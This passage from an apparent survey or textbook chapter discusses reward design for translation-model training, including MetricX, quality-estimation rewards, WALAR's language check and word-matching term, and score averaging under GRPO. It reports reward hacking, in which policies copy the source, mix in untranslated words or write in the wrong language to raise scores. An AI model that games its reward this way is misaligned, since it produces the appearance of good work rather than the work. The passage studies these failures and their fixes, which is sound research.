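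A reference can also make a reward harder to exploit, but the evidence for this is limited. Training a policy with Li and colleagues' reference-free reward model led it to write answers that people liked less than the untrained model's, while training with a metric that used references did not. In *Echo-N1*, comparing replies with a fixed reference reply modestly delayed reward exploitation, but it also capped the reward, so the delay may have come from the cap rather than the reference.

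### Quality estimation as a reward for translation

Translation researchers ran into the same problem early. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on quality estimation scores in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* and found that the reward could rise while the translations got worse. They used simple rules to detect certain bad outputs and subtracted a penalty from those outputs' rewards.

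*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that better metrics still have such weaknesses. It used MetricX-24, which gives scores from −25 to 0, to score several bad Chinese translations of an English sentence about keeping gymnastics safe for athletes.

| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented claim added | −2.05 |

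On the scale that MetricX imitates, a minor error counts for one point, so each of these outputs scored like a translation with two or three minor errors. Copying the source could get a perfect score. In certain language directions, some models trained on such rewards learned to repeat the source sentence.

A learned metric can fail to detect that a translation is in the wrong language even when it has a reference. When Kim and colleagues replaced a reference with a translation into a third language, MetricX lowered the candidate's score by less than a point on average. In their final evaluation, Liu and colleagues gave their metrics human references but still used a separate program to assign the minimum score to any translation in the wrong language. A metric that counts shared characters would catch many of these errors, because a Korean sentence shares almost no characters with a Chinese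 reference.

Liu and colleagues' solution, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. If a program detects the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is

r = MetricX score + 20 × F₁

The second term measures how well the words of the source and the candidate match in meaning. As in BERTScore, a program pairs words with similar vectors. *Precision*, P, is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the candidate, and *recall*, R, is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source. F₁ is 2PR / (P + R).

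Suppose the source has 10 words. A 10-word translation whose words all match source words has an F₁ of 1 and gets 20 points. If the policy adds five words that match nothing in the source, P falls to 10/15 while R stays at 1, so F₁ is 0.8 and the translation gets 16 points. A translation that leaves out half the source has a P of 1 and an R of 0.5, so it gets 13.3 points.

A word copied from the source matches itself perfectly, so the word-matching term meant that policies could earn reward by mixing untranslated words into their output. The language check often missed this. The researchers added another program that removes such passages before the matching.

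The term may also bring back the first charge in a different form. A good translation of an idiom often doesn't match the source word for word. If only 7 of its 10 words match any of the source's 10, F₁ is 0.7 and the translation loses 6 points compared with a literal version. MetricX would have to score the freer translation more than 6 points higher to make up for this, and it will rarely separate two good translations by that much. A policy could therefore learn translationese from this reward even without a translator's reference. This would depend on how well the vectors match whole phrases, and average benchmark scores might not reveal it.

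The method's great advantage is that it needs only ordinary text in the source language. The team trained on news sentences in 22 source languages and tested 1,414 language directions. Their version of LLaMAX, an open translation model that covers about 100 languages, did much better than the original. One evaluation metric was the MetricX model that had supplied the reward, now given references, but the team also used BLEU, a Gemini judge and human raters, which makes the improvement more credible. Many of these languages have few human translations to train on, so an imperfect reference-free reward may be the only practical one.

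### Combining the two kinds of score

If scoring against a reference is misleading in some cases and reference-free scoring is misleading in others, a developer might average the two scores. This works only if each scorer detects the mistakes that the other misses.

Suppose a reference contains a wrong name. One candidate has the correct name, and another repeats the reference's mistake. The scores below are invented.

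| | Correct name | Reference's wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the reference | 80 | 90 |
| Score without the reference | 86 | 84 |
| Average | 83 | 87 |

The reference-free scorer gives the correct candidate a higher score, but only by 2 points, so the wrong one still has the higher average. The developer would have to give the reference-free score more than five-sixths of the weight to reverse the order, and the reference would then have little influence on anything else.

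Kim and colleagues tested averages of this kind on their damaged references, and the weakness on swapped names remained. This is unsurprising because damaging the reference doesn't change a reference-free score, so an equal average halves the effect on the candidate's score but can't reverse it. The doubt about how the team made the swaps also applies to this result.

GRPO compares candidates within a group, so the score that varies more there has more influence, whatever the nominal weights. In WALAR's reward, if eight translations differ by about 1 point on MetricX and by 0.15 on F₁, the word-matching term contributes a spread of 3 points and largely decides which translations the update favours. A developer can prevent this by converting each score to standard deviations within the group before adding them, although this also magnifies the noise in a score that hardly varies.

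Some checks shouldn't be averaged with other scores. A translation into the wrong language is useless however well it reads, so WALAR's fixed reward of −25 is safer than a small deduction that a high quality score could outweigh. The check still depends on a program identifying the language correctly. The new selection program in *In the Blind* also lowered the scores of the correct Indonesian translations whose language was misidentified.

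A judge can also check the source and the reference against each other, as VCap's judge does with an image and its reference caption. A translation judge could do the same with the source text and its reference translation, but it would need to use the source better than the judges in the experiments that Gain and colleagues cite.
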